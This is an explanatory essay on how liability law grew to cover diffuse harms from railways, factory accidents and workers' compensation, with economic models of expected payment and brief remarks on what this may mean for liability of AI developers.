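# How the law expanded liability when new technologies spread harm widely, and what carries over to AI

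## What an injured person must prove, and how harms escape the law

Liability law determines when a person or firm must pay for harming someone else. The basic case has one injurer and one victim, such as a driver who hits a pedestrian or a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg. But railways, factories, mass-produced drugs, asbestos, chemical waste and nuclear power could injure many people, sometimes decades later and often through the combined acts of several firms. Courts and legislatures responded by dropping the requirement to prove fault for some activities, making causation easier to prove, dividing damages among producers, holding one contributor liable for the whole harm, or setting up compensation funds. Artificial intelligence poses a similar problem, since one firm may build a system, another adapt it and a third offer it to the public.

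A *diffuse harm* is one that falls on many victims, comes from many contributors or builds up over many years, so its individual causes are hard to trace. An *accountability gap* is a harm that someone caused but for which no victim can make anyone pay. Diffuse harms often become accountability gaps because of what an ordinary claimant has to prove.

### The elements of a claim

Most claims for accidental injury rest on *negligence*, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The US Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a motorist who causes a fatal crash while looking at a phone. The motorist owed other road users a duty of reasonable care and breached it by looking at the phone. The claimant must then show that the injury would not have happened without the breach (*but-for causation*) and that the motorist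 could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The loss must also be of a kind that courts recognise, such as physical injury or damage to property. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for lost revenue alone.

Textbooks and judges count anywhere from two to five of these elements, depending on how they group them, according to the UBC Wiki, a reference site at the University of British Columbia. Scholars who prefer five want to separate but-for causation, a question of fact, from the legal question of whether the harm was too remote.

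But-for causation requires the injured person to prove that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's breach. Suppose a speeding driver hits a child who runs out from behind a van, and a car within the speed limit would have hit the child just as hard. The driver was careless and the car did the damage, but the negligence claim fails because the speeding made no difference.

The claimant must prove each element on the *balance of probabilities*, which American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. This means showing that the element is more likely true than not. PFPH Law's client guide, *What are the 4 elements of a negligence claim?*, contrasts this with the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which is harder to meet. Under the civil standard, a claimant who shows a 51 percent probability of causation recovers the whole loss, while one who shows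 49 percent recovers nothing.

### Who pays, and how much

Under *strict liability* the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the use of explosives as an example. A demolition firm that cracks a neighbour's wall must pay for the damage even if its crew did everything properly. The neighbour still has to prove that the blast, and not subsidence, caused it.

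Negligence and strict liability determine whether a party is liable. When several parties are liable for the same loss, separate rules determine how much the victim can collect from each. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the whole loss from any one of them. The Law Commission of Ontario gives the example of a $100,000 loss for which three defendants are 70, 20 and 10 percent responsible. The victim may collect all $100,000 from the 20 percent defendant, who can then claim *contribution* of $70,000 and $10,000 from the other two. If both are insolvent, that defendant bears the full $100,000.

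Under *several liability*, each party pays only its own share, so on the same facts the victim collects $20,000 from the solvent defendant and loses the other $80,000. The choice between the two rules largely determines who bears the risk that a wrongdoer has no money. Lawyers for claimants in Ontario argued that an innocent victim should not bear it. The opposing worry is that under joint and several liability, a party with a fifth of the responsibility can pay for everything, as in the example.

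Juries can divide a loss by percentages when they know who the parties are. In *McDermott, Inc. v. AmClyde*, which arose from a construction accident in the Gulf of Mexico, the jury set damages at $2.1 million and assigned AmClyde 32 percent of the responsibility, which came to $672,000.

### Five ways a harm escapes

An accountability gap can arise in five ways. The claimant may be unable to prove fault, prove the cause, or identify which of several parties is responsible. The responsible party may be unable to pay. Or each loss may be too small, or come to light too late, for anyone to sue over it.

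To prove fault, an injured person needs evidence of the care the defendant took and of the care that would have been reasonable. Both can be hard to get when the defendant runs a complicated process out of public view. Shavell points out that a court applying strict liability has to observe only the harm. Some harm also happens without any fault. A careful blasting firm will still break some windows, and under negligence the neighbours pay for the glass. The firm then has no reason to blast less often, because it pays no damages for careful blasts.

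Proof of cause fails most often where the injury has other possible origins. Suppose a town would see 100 cases of some cancer anyway, and a factory's emissions add 40 more. If nothing distinguishes one case from another, each of the 140 patients can show only a 40 in 140 probability, about 29 percent, that the factory caused their cancer. This falls short of the more-likely-than-not standard, so all of them lose, and the factory pays nothing for the 40 cancers it caused. The same standard can also make a factory pay too much. If the emissions had added 150 cases, each patient's probability would be 60 percent, and the factory could have to pay for all 250 cases, including the 100 it did not cause. Shavell warns that this kind of excess liability can make worthwhile production unprofitable.

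An injured person may know what caused the harm but not who is responsible. Donald Gifford (2006), in *The Death of Causation*, observes that people made ill by cigarettes or asbestos insulation often cannot identify the manufacturer whose product harmed them. If three makers sold identical goods in equal amounts, the probability that any one of them caused the harm is one third, so a claimant who is certain that one of the three did it still loses against each. Shavell (1983), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, treated uncertainty about whether a party or background causes did the harm, and uncertainty about which of several parties did it, as variants of one problem. His model favours liability in proportion to the probability of causation over any all-or-nothing test. Under such a rule, the factory in the first example would pay each of the 140 patients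 29 percent of the loss, for a total of about the cost of 40 cancers.

A claimant can meet all these requirements and still find that the defendant has too little money to pay. Lawyers call such a defendant *judgment-proof*. The term sometimes covers only people with no assets, but economists use it for anyone unable to pay the full sum, which can include a large company if its product poisons enough people.

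Small losses escape the law because suing costs more than the victim would recover. Shavell imagines a harm that is certain to occur, is smaller than the cost of suing, and that the injurer could prevent for a hundredth of its value. Nobody sues, so the injurer has no reason to prevent it. If a million people suffer such a harm, the total waste is large. Harms that appear late escape because time limits on claims run out, or because the responsible firm fails or dissolves before the disease appears.

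### What a firm expects to pay

Compensation is only one purpose of liability. It is also an expensive way to deliver money: estimates that Shavell cites put the legal and other costs at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, well above the cost of ordinary insurance. He concludes that the case for the system must rest in good part on the incentive it gives injurers to reduce risk. A short formula captures how the five gaps weaken that incentive:

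expected payment = p × min(H, A)

H is the harm, A is the firm's assets, and p is the chance that victims identify the firm, sue it and win. The other factor, min(H, A), is the smaller of H and A, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. The chance p is lower when it is hard to prove fault or cause, tell defendants apart or bring suit at all. Assets smaller than the harm reduce min(H, A).

Suppose a firm's product will do $1,000,000 of harm unless the firm spends $300,000 on a precaution that prevents it. The precaution is worth buying because it saves $700,000 overall. The firm has ample assets but only a 10% chance of having to pay for the harm, so its expected payment is 0.1 × $1,000,000, or $100,000. If it considers only its own costs, it won't buy the precaution unless the chance of having to pay is above 30%.

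If the firm has $500,000 in assets and p is still 0.1, its expected payment falls to 0.1 × $500,000, or $50,000, so it has even less reason to buy the precaution. It would do so only if its chance of having to pay exceeded 0.6. With assets of $300,000 or less, it would not buy the precaution even if victims always sued and always won.

The formula simplifies one in Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, where the firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}. In Shavell's notation, p(x) is the chance of an accident at a given level of care, q is the chance of a lawsuit, h is the harm and y is the firm's assets. The example above is the special case in which the accident is certain without the precaution and impossible with it, and q takes the place of p.

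Courts could make up for a low p by raising damages when a suit succeeds. If one injurer in ten pays, awarding ten times the harm would bring the expected payment back to $1,000,000. But this works only if the injurer can pay the larger award. A firm with $2,000,000 in assets facing a $10,000,000 award would expect to pay only a tenth of its assets, or $200,000, and would still skip the precaution.

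*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the fullest early account of the asset problem and credits J. S. Summers with analysing part of it in 1983. Shavell writes that an injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000. As a result, the injurer takes too little care and engages too much in the risky activity. His example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, just because it could never lose more than the $100 million.

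Such firms also won't reliably insure themselves. If the injurer with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would otherwise never bear, so many such firms will sensibly buy less cover or none.

Shavell also argued that when a firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause, negligence gives it more reason to take care than strict liability does, because a careful firm owes nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability care only makes payment less likely. For example, a firm might have $200,000 and a plant with a 50 percent chance of doing $1,000,000 of harm, which $90,000 of care would cut to 10 percent. Under strict liability, the care would lower the firm's expected payment from $100,000 to $20,000, saving it only $80,000, so it would not take the care. Under negligence, the care would lower the expected payment from $100,000 to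 zero, so the firm would spend the $90,000.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, objected that this reasoning leaves out but-for causation. A careless firm owes nothing for accidents that proper care would not have prevented, here the remaining 10 percent. If courts can identify those accidents, carelessness costs the firm $80,000 under negligence too, and the advantage disappears.

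Their paper also separates two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. A low chance of having to pay reduces a firm's expected liability in proportion, so the firm takes somewhat less care of every kind. Limited assets cap what the firm can lose, and the effect of that cap depends on the precaution. Suppose sprinklers could not prevent a fire but would reduce the damage from $1,000,000 to $400,000. A firm with $200,000 loses everything in either case, so it has no reason to install them at any price. A cap can also produce too much care when the firm pays for safety out of the same assets that victims would claim, because each dollar it spends reduces what it can lose in court.

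Direct regulation does not depend on p or A in the same way as liability, because the regulator can require the precaution before any harm occurs. Its weakness in Shavell's 1983 model is that the regulator sets one standard for all firms without knowing each firm's risk, which the firm itself knows. Regulation alone does better when p or A is very low, and combining it with liability does better when the dilution is milder.

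Courts and legislatures often respond to new kinds of harm by expanding liability, but they may not close every gap that a new technology opens. In *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, Gifford (2018) argues that locomotives and other machines led American law to replace strict liability with negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) reports that many states, beginning in the 1980s, cut back the rights that injured consumers had gained since the 1960s.

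## Railways and liability without proof of fault

Steam railways spread from the 1830s and injured people on a scale that courts had not seen before. Gifford puts the American toll in the 1890s at roughly 6,000 deaths and 40,000 injuries a year. Before steam, most accidents involved hand tools, horses or wagons, and the person responsible was often a relative or friend of the victim. Locomotives caused far worse injuries, often to passengers or passers-by whom the company's staff did not know.

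Wilde (2019) points out in *Railway Sparks* that railways also spread harm over a wider area, since earlier industry had troubled only the land around it, while a locomotive carried a furnace through miles of farmland. The engineer George Stephenson told a House of Lords committee in 1836 that men had stood guard along the Leicester and Swannington line the previous summer to keep the cornfields from catching fire. A farmhouse and several other buildings burned anyway.

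Negligence law was poorly suited to railway accidents. The witnesses to any carelessness were usually the company's own crew. Ernst also observes in *The Development of Traffic Liability* that requiring fault made little sense when some accidents were unavoidable with the technology of the time.

### Proof of fault in America

American courts nevertheless moved towards negligence. Most legal historians, including Gifford, hold that in 1820 a person who injured another generally had to pay, and that by 1870 the victim had to prove that the other person had been careless. The case usually cited as the landmark is *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), in which a man swinging a stick to part two fighting dogs struck a bystander. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts ruled that the bystander could not recover damages without showing that the man had failed to take due care.

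Victims who proved a railway negligent often still lost, because any carelessness of their own defeated the whole claim. A wagon driver whose attention lapsed for a moment at a crossing recovered nothing, however negligent the railway had been. Injured railway workers faced further defences, which Congress cut back in 1908. Some courts made it easier for passengers to recover. In Pennsylvania, *Sullivan v. Philadelphia & Reading Railroad* (1858) established that when a railway hurt a blameless passenger, the law presumed negligence and the company had to disprove it.

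### The Prussian act of 1838 and the German act of 1871

Prussia, by contrast, made railway companies liable without proof of fault in 1838, when it had only one short line, between Berlin and Potsdam. Under its Railway Act, as translated in Brüggemeier's *Risk and Strict Liability* (2012), the company was liable for all damage to the passengers and goods it carried, and to other persons and their goods. It could avoid liability only by proving that the injured person's own fault or an unavoidable external event had caused the damage. The dangerous nature of railways did not count as such an event, so a company could not excuse a fire by showing that even the best engines throw sparks.

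The rule owed much to Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the leading German jurist of the time, whose opinion the Prussian State Council had requested. Martín-Casals's *Technological Change and the Development of Liability for Fault* sets out Savigny's reasons. He compared passengers to the guests of an inn, since innkeepers had long been liable for their guests' losses without proof of fault. He argued that landowners should also be compensated without proof of fault, because sparks often escaped when nobody had been careless and railways ran over such distances that precautions could not prevent the damage. In his view, leaving the loss with landowners would amount to taking their property without compensation. He did not propose the same rule for factories or steamboats.

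The Prussian act gave victims less than its wording suggests. As in America, even the slightest carelessness by the victim defeated a claim, and Martín-Casals reports that the courts found some reason to refuse compensation in most cases of fire damage to land. Companies also wrote waivers into their contracts with passengers and workers. Legislation barred such waivers in transport contracts in 1861 and in employment contracts in 1869.

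The German Empire adopted a similar rule for its whole territory in 1871. If someone was killed or injured in the operation of a railway, the company had to pay unless it could prove an act of God or the victim's own fault. Companies could not contract out of this liability, and the act did not cap it. The act did not cover property damage, which in Prussia remained under the 1838 act until 1940. From 1900 a careless victim lost only part of the compensation instead of all of it.

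Under both acts, removing fault from the case removed most of the victim's difficulty, because the cause was usually obvious after a collision.

### Deodands and the claim for bereaved families

English law already had a penalty that did not depend on fault. When an object or animal killed someone, the coroner's jury, which investigated sudden deaths, could declare it a *deodand*. The owner forfeited the thing, or its value, to the Crown or to a local lord who held the right. A cartwheel might be worth a few shillings, but a locomotive was worth far more. On Christmas Eve 1841 a Great Western train ran into a landslip at Sonning, near Reading, and nine passengers died. The jury set a deodand of £1,000.

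None of that money was meant for the families. Since *Baker v. Bolton* (1808), English judges had held that nobody could sue for the death of another person. If a railway's negligence killed a passenger outright, his widow could recover nothing, even though he could have recovered damages if he had survived with crippling injuries.

Parliament changed both rules at once. Hansard's *House Of Commons* minutes for 11 August 1846 list two bills as passed, one to abolish deodands and one to compensate for deaths by accident. The first, which Western Australia still publishes as *Deodands abolition (1846) (Imp)*, ended all such forfeitures from 1 September. The second became the Fatal Accidents Act 1846. It allowed a claim for the benefit of the dead person's spouse, parents and children if the victim could have sued had he lived.

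Because of that condition, a widow had to prove that the company had been negligent, whereas a jury could impose a deodand even on a careful company. Judges also limited her compensation to financial losses, such as her husband's lost wages, and in *Blake v. Midland Railway* (1852) refused any payment for grief. The reform sent the money to the people who had suffered the loss, but it also gave railways a defence they had not had before.

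### Who paid for spark fires

Railway fires raised the question of how far liability should extend when damage spreads. In July 1854 a New York Central Railroad engine that was carelessly handled or in poor condition set fire to the railway's woodshed in Syracuse. The fire spread to a house 130 feet away and destroyed it. In *Ryan v. New York Central R.R. Co* (1866), New York's highest court refused the owner compensation.

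Judge Hunt reasoned that a negligent party is liable only for the natural and expected results of its acts. People should expect a building to burn when sparks land on it, but whether the fire reaches the next building depends on the wind, the heat and the building materials, which the railway does not control. Since the first building belonged to the railway, the neighbours could recover nothing. Hunt conceded that fires often spread this way, which weakens his claim that nobody would expect it.

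Hunt also argued that a householder could insure his own house but not his neighbour's, because he had no legal interest in it. If one careless owner had to pay for every house a fire reached, no private fortune would be large enough, and Hunt thought such liability "would be the destruction of all civilized society". It was cheaper for each owner to insure his own property. This is a serious argument about kitchen fires, but it is weaker for a railway, which starts fires regularly and can add their cost to its fares.

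Six years later the same court, the New York Court of Appeals, narrowed the rule in *Webb v. Rome, Watertown & Ogdensburgh Railroad* (1872). Railway employees testified that the engines had the best spark-prevention devices in practical use, all in good order, but the court still approved leaving the question of negligence to the jury. It also held that a person whose negligent fire spreads from his own premises to the land next door must pay for what burns there.

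Massachusetts had already settled the matter by statute. An act of 1837 made railways pay for fires from their engines unless they could show that they had taken all due care. In 1840 the legislature removed that exception. The statute also gave each railway an *insurable interest* in property along its route, so it could insure buildings it did not own. This answered the insurance objection a quarter of a century before Hunt raised it. In 1847 Chief Justice Shaw, who decided *Brown v. Kendall* three years later, applied the statute to a building across the street from the one the sparks had first set on fire.

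Connecticut adopted the same rule in stages. Its courts at first required landowners to prove negligence, which turned out to be extremely difficult even when the railway had been negligent. In 1840 the legislature made the fire evidence of negligence, which the company then had to rebut. But companies could easily produce testimony that they had been careful, and landowners were poorly placed to answer it. In 1881 the legislature made railways liable for fires whether or not they had been negligent, unless the owner's own carelessness had contributed.

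In *St. Louis and San Francisco Railway Company v. Mathews* (1897), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Missouri statute that made railways liable for fires started by their locomotives, without proof of fault. In August 1887 a locomotive had set fire to a house, a barn and outbuildings in St. Louis County. The trial judge told the jury to find for the owner if the fire came from the engine, and refused to let the company defend itself by showing it had taken care. The company argued that the statute took its property without due process of law, singled out railways for unequal treatment and broke the terms of its charter. Justice Gray answered with a long survey of the law of fire. Under the old English common law, a householder was liable for a fire that spread from his premises unless a violent storm or some other accident he could not have foreseen had carried it. Missouri's rule was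 therefore not new, and the Court upheld it.

Several state courts reasoned, without relying on history, that when a careful railway burns a careful farmer's barn, one innocent party must bear the loss. The Iowa court thought the legislature could choose the party whose property had caused it. American Heritage, a history magazine, links the laws that made claims against railways easier to the farmers' movements of the 1870s and 1890s, which attacked the companies' fares and power.

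Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that this rule gives farmers no reason to keep crops away from the track, because the railway pays for any that burn. Suppose a strip beside the line yields a crop worth £50 that costs £30 to grow, and sparks burn it four years in five. With full compensation, the farmer makes £20 every year by planting. But the crop reaches market only one year in five, so on average £30 of work and seed produces £10 of food, and it would be better to leave the strip bare. The argument is weaker where a cheap device on the engine would stop the sparks, and Wilde notes that Coase mentioned such devices only in passing.

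British litigation centred on those devices, called spark arresters. Parliament had authorised most lines by statute, and in *Vaughan v. Taff Vale Railway* (1860) the appeal judges decided that a company running locomotives under that authority was liable for fires only if it had been negligent. Courts at first treated fitting an arrester as the only way to show proper care. According to Wilde, the companies gradually weakened that requirement, case by case. The Railway Fires Act 1905 let farmers recover up to £100 for burnt crops without proving fault. Martín-Casals reports that this limit was apparently enough in 99 percent of cases. Larger losses and burnt buildings remained under the old rules.

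### Rylands v. Fletcher and abnormally dangerous activities

English judges stated a general principle of strict liability in a dispute over a flooded mine. John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found disused mine shafts under the site but did not seal them properly, and when the reservoir filled, water broke through into Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but in 1866 Justice Blackburn held him liable. Under Blackburn's rule, a person who brings onto his land something likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage its escape causes, unless the victim's own fault or an act of God caused the escape. These defences are nearly the same as those in the Prussian act.

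The House of Lords affirmed the decision in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), and Lord Cairns limited it to "non-natural" uses of land. Locomotive sparks seem to fit the rule, and that same year Blackburn held the Festiniog Railway liable for a fire although it had taken all reasonable precautions. But Festiniog's charter did not mention locomotives. Railways with express authority to use them kept the defence from *Vaughan*, so strict liability, as Wilde describes it, disappeared from most spark cases almost as soon as it emerged. Later judges narrowed the rule further. In *Read v. Lyons* (1947), an inspector injured by a shell explosion inside a munitions factory lost because nothing had escaped from the premises.

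American courts were divided over the English rule. New York rejected it in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), after a paper mill's steam boiler exploded and landed on a neighbour's property. The court reasoned that society needed factories and railways and that everyone shared in the benefits. Other states accepted some form of the rule, mostly for blasting and the storage of explosives. The American Law Institute, whose restatements of the law guide many courts, grouped these cases in 1938 as "ultrahazardous" activities and later renamed them "abnormally dangerous". Its 1977 version listed six factors for judges to weigh, including the activity's value to the community. The current version requires that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common use.

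Courts apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities narrowly. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic and flammable chemical in a rail yard near Chicago, and the yard's owner sued the manufacturer that had shipped it. The appeals court refused to apply strict liability. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. Under this reasoning, a defendant can avoid strict liability by showing that reasonable care would have prevented the harm, and AI developers could make the same argument against proposals to hold them strictly liable.

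### Why American law moved to negligence

Historians agree more about the change than about its cause. Morton Horwitz argued that judges subsidized growing industries by relieving them of the cost of accidents. States had supported canals openly, with monopolies and public debt. Paying railways in cash would have meant higher taxes and a political fight, whereas few voters noticed a change in legal doctrine. Lawrence Friedman attributed the change to a widespread wish for railways among farmers, merchants and investors, rather than to a conspiracy.

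Gary Schwartz replied with a study of nineteenth-century cases in New Hampshire and California. Judges there were reluctant to excuse risks on economic grounds and often let victims recover damages from railways and other businesses. He also found elements of negligence law before 1830 and concluded that the doctrine had evolved gradually. Gifford objects that Schwartz's sample left out New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, the centres of law and industry. Schwartz later backed away from sweeping statements about how new the doctrine was.

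Posner had earlier read accident opinions from 1875 to 1905 and found no systematic bias towards industry. He thought the rules were meant to produce the level of safety that was worth its cost. His cases begin after the change to negligence was complete, so they are better evidence of how judges applied the rule than of why they adopted it.

Gifford attributes the change to the new machines and points to four factors: how often a technology injures people, how severely, how hard it is for victims to prove their claims, and how useful the technology seems. Frequent and severe injuries raised the total that railways might owe. Judges weighed that total against the railways' value and made claims harder to win. Later, when machinery made proof difficult for workers and consumers, the same factors helped lead legislatures and courts to make claims easier to win.

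The explanation fits the American record, but largely because it could also fit the opposite outcome. Gifford acknowledges that more frequent or more severe injuries may lead a society to protect either the victims or the companies that injure them. Prussia had the same engines and the same hopes for them, but it made its railways pay for the harm they caused. Massachusetts made railways pay for fires while its courts were moving towards requiring proof of negligence for most other accidents.

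Kenneth Abraham and G. Edward White found that injury claims rose sharply only a decade or two after railways and streetcars had become common in cities. Before then, many states barred injured people from testifying in their own cases, and 31 states had lifted that bar by the 1880s. If few people could sue successfully in the 1840s, a flood of claims cannot have moved judges in that decade, though fear of one might have. Gifford accepts that the bar on testimony delayed the change but maintains that industrial accidents were the underlying cause.

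### Effects on growth and safety

Historians have better figures for the growth of railways than for the effect of liability on their safety. Germany had 61 kilometres of track in 1835–36, none of it in Prussia. By 1879 it had almost 43,000, including almost 27,000 in Prussia. Brüggemeier concludes that the 1838 act did not hinder this rapid expansion. This is only partial evidence that railways could afford strict liability, because waivers and restrictive courts kept the Prussian companies from paying for everything the act appeared to cover.

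The effect of strict liability on railway safety is largely unmeasured. The Iowa court suggested in the 1870s that it might encourage railways to invent and use better equipment, but said only experience would show whether it did. British railways mostly paid for fires only if they were negligent, and their engines were still setting fires when main-line steam ended in 1968. That is consistent with the Iowa court's suggestion but does not test it. A fair test would compare the change in fires per mile run in Connecticut after 1881 with the change in a state that still required proof of negligence. Deaths would be harder to compare because brakes, signals, speeds and traffic all changed during the same decades.

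## Factory accidents and compensation without a lawsuit

A railway sued by an injured worker could avoid paying damages if the worker had been careless, if a fellow employee had caused the accident, or if the danger was an ordinary part of the job. Courts applied the same rules to factories and mines. Legislatures at first only limited these defences. Later, beginning with Germany in 1884, they replaced the lawsuit with a fixed payment that did not depend on fault.

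### Three defences

Two of the defences go back to *Priestley v Fowler* (1837). Fowler, a butcher, sent his servant Priestley out with goods in an overloaded van. The van broke down, and Priestley broke his thigh in the fall. A jury awarded him £100 after hearing evidence that Fowler knew about the overloading, but the Court of Exchequer overturned the award.

Lord Abinger, the presiding judge, had no precedent for a servant suing his master, so he considered what might follow if he allowed the claim. A footman could sue over a drunken coachman, and any servant could sue if the chambermaid put him in a damp bed. Abinger also thought a servant was free to refuse dangerous work and usually knew the risk as well as his master did. A servant could plausibly see that a van was overloaded, but he was much less likely to know that a boiler was worn or a mine roof badly supported.

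In *Priestley v. Fowler (1837) and the Emerging Tort of Negligence*, Stein (2003) calls *Priestley* the first known recorded decision in an employee's suit over a workplace injury. He reads the case as a failed attempt to make employers owe their workers a duty of care, and traces the English rule about fellow employees to a later case, *Hutchinson v. York*.

In America the leading case was *Farwell v. Boston and Worcester Railroad* (1842). Nicholas Farwell drove a locomotive that ran off the track because a switchman had left a switch in the wrong position, and the accident crushed his right hand. Chief Justice Shaw of Massachusetts accepted that a passenger could have recovered damages, but he reasoned that Farwell had agreed to a wage that already included payment for the job's risks, including careless colleagues. He also thought workers would watch one another more closely if they could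 not claim against the company. Farwell's lawyer objected that an engine driver could not supervise a switchman, but Shaw would not make an exception for employees in different departments.

This became known as the *fellow-servant rule*. *Assumption of risk* barred claims over dangers that a worker knew about or that came with the trade, such as a steeplejack's fall. Theodore Roosevelt wrote in 1909 about a young woman who lost her hand in a factory machine. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, she had warned her supervisor that the machine was dangerous, but the courts ruled for the company under this defence. *Contributory negligence* barred claims by workers whose own carelessness had helped cause the accident, as it did claims by careless wagon drivers at railway crossings.

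Shaw's argument depends on whether employers paid higher wages for riskier work. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, report that men in more dangerous industries earned more between 1884 and 1903. The extra pay covered 63 percent of the additional expected loss from accidents in Kansas, 38 percent in Maine and 220 percent in California. They found no such premium for women in Indianapolis or children in New Jersey. Workers who received extra pay could not easily buy insurance with it. In 1919 the insurer Aetna limited accidental death cover for coal miners to as little as $250, while a physician could buy $10,000.

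### What families received

A worker had to prove negligence before any of the defences applied. According to *Historical Development of Workmens Compensation*, a chapter from a US national commission, the usual witnesses were fellow workers who did not want to testify against their employer. A court decision could take four years, so most families settled or gave up.

Fishback and Kantor collected samples of fatal accidents from five states, mostly from the decade before those states changed their laws. About 43 percent of the victims' families received nothing from the employer. The average payment, including those families, was 56 percent of one year's earnings, while the lost wages were worth ten to twenty years' earnings. In one Pennsylvania sample, two-thirds of families had accident-related expenses larger than the employer's payment.

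These figures could have arisen even if courts and companies were following the law. Investigators who surveyed the causes of accidents attributed between 0.2 and 47.8 percent of them to the employer's negligence. Even a perfectly accurate fault rule would therefore have denied compensation to more than half of the victims. Better judges, cheaper lawyers and braver witnesses could not have helped people whose accidents were nobody's fault.

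### Half-measures

Legislatures began by cutting back the defences. Georgia abolished the fellow-servant rule in 1855, but only for railway companies. By 1907, 26 states had some form of employer liability act, according to Open Casebook, a collection of law-school teaching materials. Most of these acts abolished the fellow-servant rule, and a few limited the other two defences.

Britain's Employers' Liability Act 1880 let workers sue their employers over the negligence of a supervisor, or of anyone in charge of railway signals, points or trains. A British worker in Farwell's position could now have sued over the switch. The act capped damages at about three years' earnings, and the courts soon allowed employers to make workers sign away their rights under it.

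The Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908 went further for American railway workers engaged in interstate commerce. Congress had passed a similar law in 1906, but the Supreme Court struck it down because it also covered workers whose work involved only commerce within a single state. The 1908 act abolished the fellow-servant rule. A worker who was partly at fault now lost only part of his damages, and the railway could not plead assumption of risk if it had broken a federal safety law. Congress abolished that defence completely in 1939. Railway workers still sue under the act and have to prove negligence.

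None of these laws helped workers whose employers had not been negligent, and many injuries came from running a dangerous business in the normal way.

### The bargain

Germany was the first country to compensate injured workers without a lawsuit. Before then, under its act of 1871, injured miners, quarrymen and factory workers had to prove fault, though victims of railway accidents did not. In 1877 the provincial government in Düsseldorf reported that such workers very rarely went to court and often received nothing. Employers were dissatisfied too, because they thought judges sided with workers and awarded unreasonable sums.

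*Incentives that Saved Lives* (Guinnane and Streb, 2012) describes the accident insurance law that Otto von Bismarck's government introduced in 1884. A permanently disabled worker received medical care and a pension of two-thirds of his last earnings. If he died, his widow received 20 percent of his earnings until she remarried and each child received 15 percent until the age of 15, up to a total of 60 percent. Employers paid for these benefits through compulsory insurance associations with other firms in their industry. In return, the law barred workers from suing them. Workers still bore part of the cost because they contributed to the health insurance that covered medical care for the first thirteen weeks.

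Britain's Workmen's Compensation Act 1897 covered railways, mines, factories and some other dangerous workplaces. An injured worker received up to half his wages, capped at £1 a week. Dependants of a worker who died received about three years' earnings, with a minimum of £150 and a maximum of £300. Unlike the German law, the act did not require employers to insure, and a worker could still choose to sue over the employer's own negligence. Parliament extended the scheme to most other workers in 1906.

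New York passed a compulsory compensation law for dangerous trades in 1910. Earl Ives, a railway switchman, claimed compensation under it after an accident that was not the company's fault. In *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway* (1911), the state's highest court struck the law down. The judges found the economic arguments for the law strong but held that making a blameless employer pay took its property without due process. The U.S. Supreme Court had rejected much the same argument in 1897, when it upheld Missouri's law on railway fires. The day after the *Ives* decision, a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York City killed more than 140 workers, many trapped by inadequate exits.

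New York amended its constitution in 1913 and passed a new compulsory compensation law. Jacob White, a night watchman on a railway construction site, died at work the following year, and his widow claimed compensation. In *New York Central Railroad v. White* (1917), a unanimous Supreme Court upheld the law. Justice Mahlon Pitney reasoned that nobody has a right to keep the common law unchanged. The employer had to pay for accidents that were not its fault, but no longer risked a large jury award. The worker gave up the chance of such an award for a smaller but certain payment. Pitney doubted that a state could abolish the old claims without putting something adequate in their place.

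By then many other states had similar laws, and 43 adopted them between 1911 and 1921. Kantor and Fishback argue that the laws spread because employers, workers and insurers all expected to gain. Employers could predict their accident costs and pass some of them on through lower wages. Workers got better insurance than they could buy for themselves, and insurers could sell more of it.

### One death under both systems

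Suppose a New Jersey factory worker earning $14.83 a week, the national average in 1911, dies in an accident and leaves a wife and two children. New Jersey's 1911 law gives the family 45 percent of his wage, or $6.67 a week, for 300 weeks. At 5 percent interest, the payments are worth $1,840 when they begin. The law also gives the family $100 for the funeral, for a total of $1,940.

Under the old system, the family sues for his lost wages, which are worth at least ten years' earnings, or about $7,400. Suppose the family has a 20 percent chance of proving negligence and overcoming the defences, the lawyer takes 30 percent of any award, and the money arrives after four years. If the family wins, it receives $5,180 after the lawyer's share. Discounted at 5 percent a year for the four-year wait, that is worth about $4,260, and a 20 percent chance of receiving it is worth about $850.

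The lawsuit would be worth more than $1,940 on average only if the family's chance of winning were above about 46 percent. Even with that chance, more than half of such families would get nothing. The example also overstates the lawsuit's value because it assumes full damages. In three of four samples that Fishback and Kantor examined, fewer than 1 percent of families received more than four years' earnings.

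The bargain is less one-sided for the employer. The employer now pays $1,940 for every death instead of $7,400 for some of them, so on average it pays more only if families would otherwise have won fewer than about one case in four. In the formula from the first section, compensation raises p, the chance of having to pay, almost to 1, but the employer pays for only part of H, the harm. Compulsory insurance also makes the payment independent of A, the employer's assets, so a victim's family still gets paid if the firm fails.

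### Payments and wages after the change

The reform quickly achieved its main goal of paying more victims. In 1915, only 2.9 percent of bereaved families in Ohio and 9.4 percent in Connecticut received nothing under the new laws. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) also compares payments for all accidents. Wisconsin employers paid about 25 cents in benefits per $100 of wages in 1906 and 82 cents in 1913, after the change. New York's wage benefits became 1.75 to 2.5 times as generous, depending on how many unreported accidents one assumes under the old system. Benefits at a Virginia coal company rose 74 percent, even under one of the least generous laws in the country.

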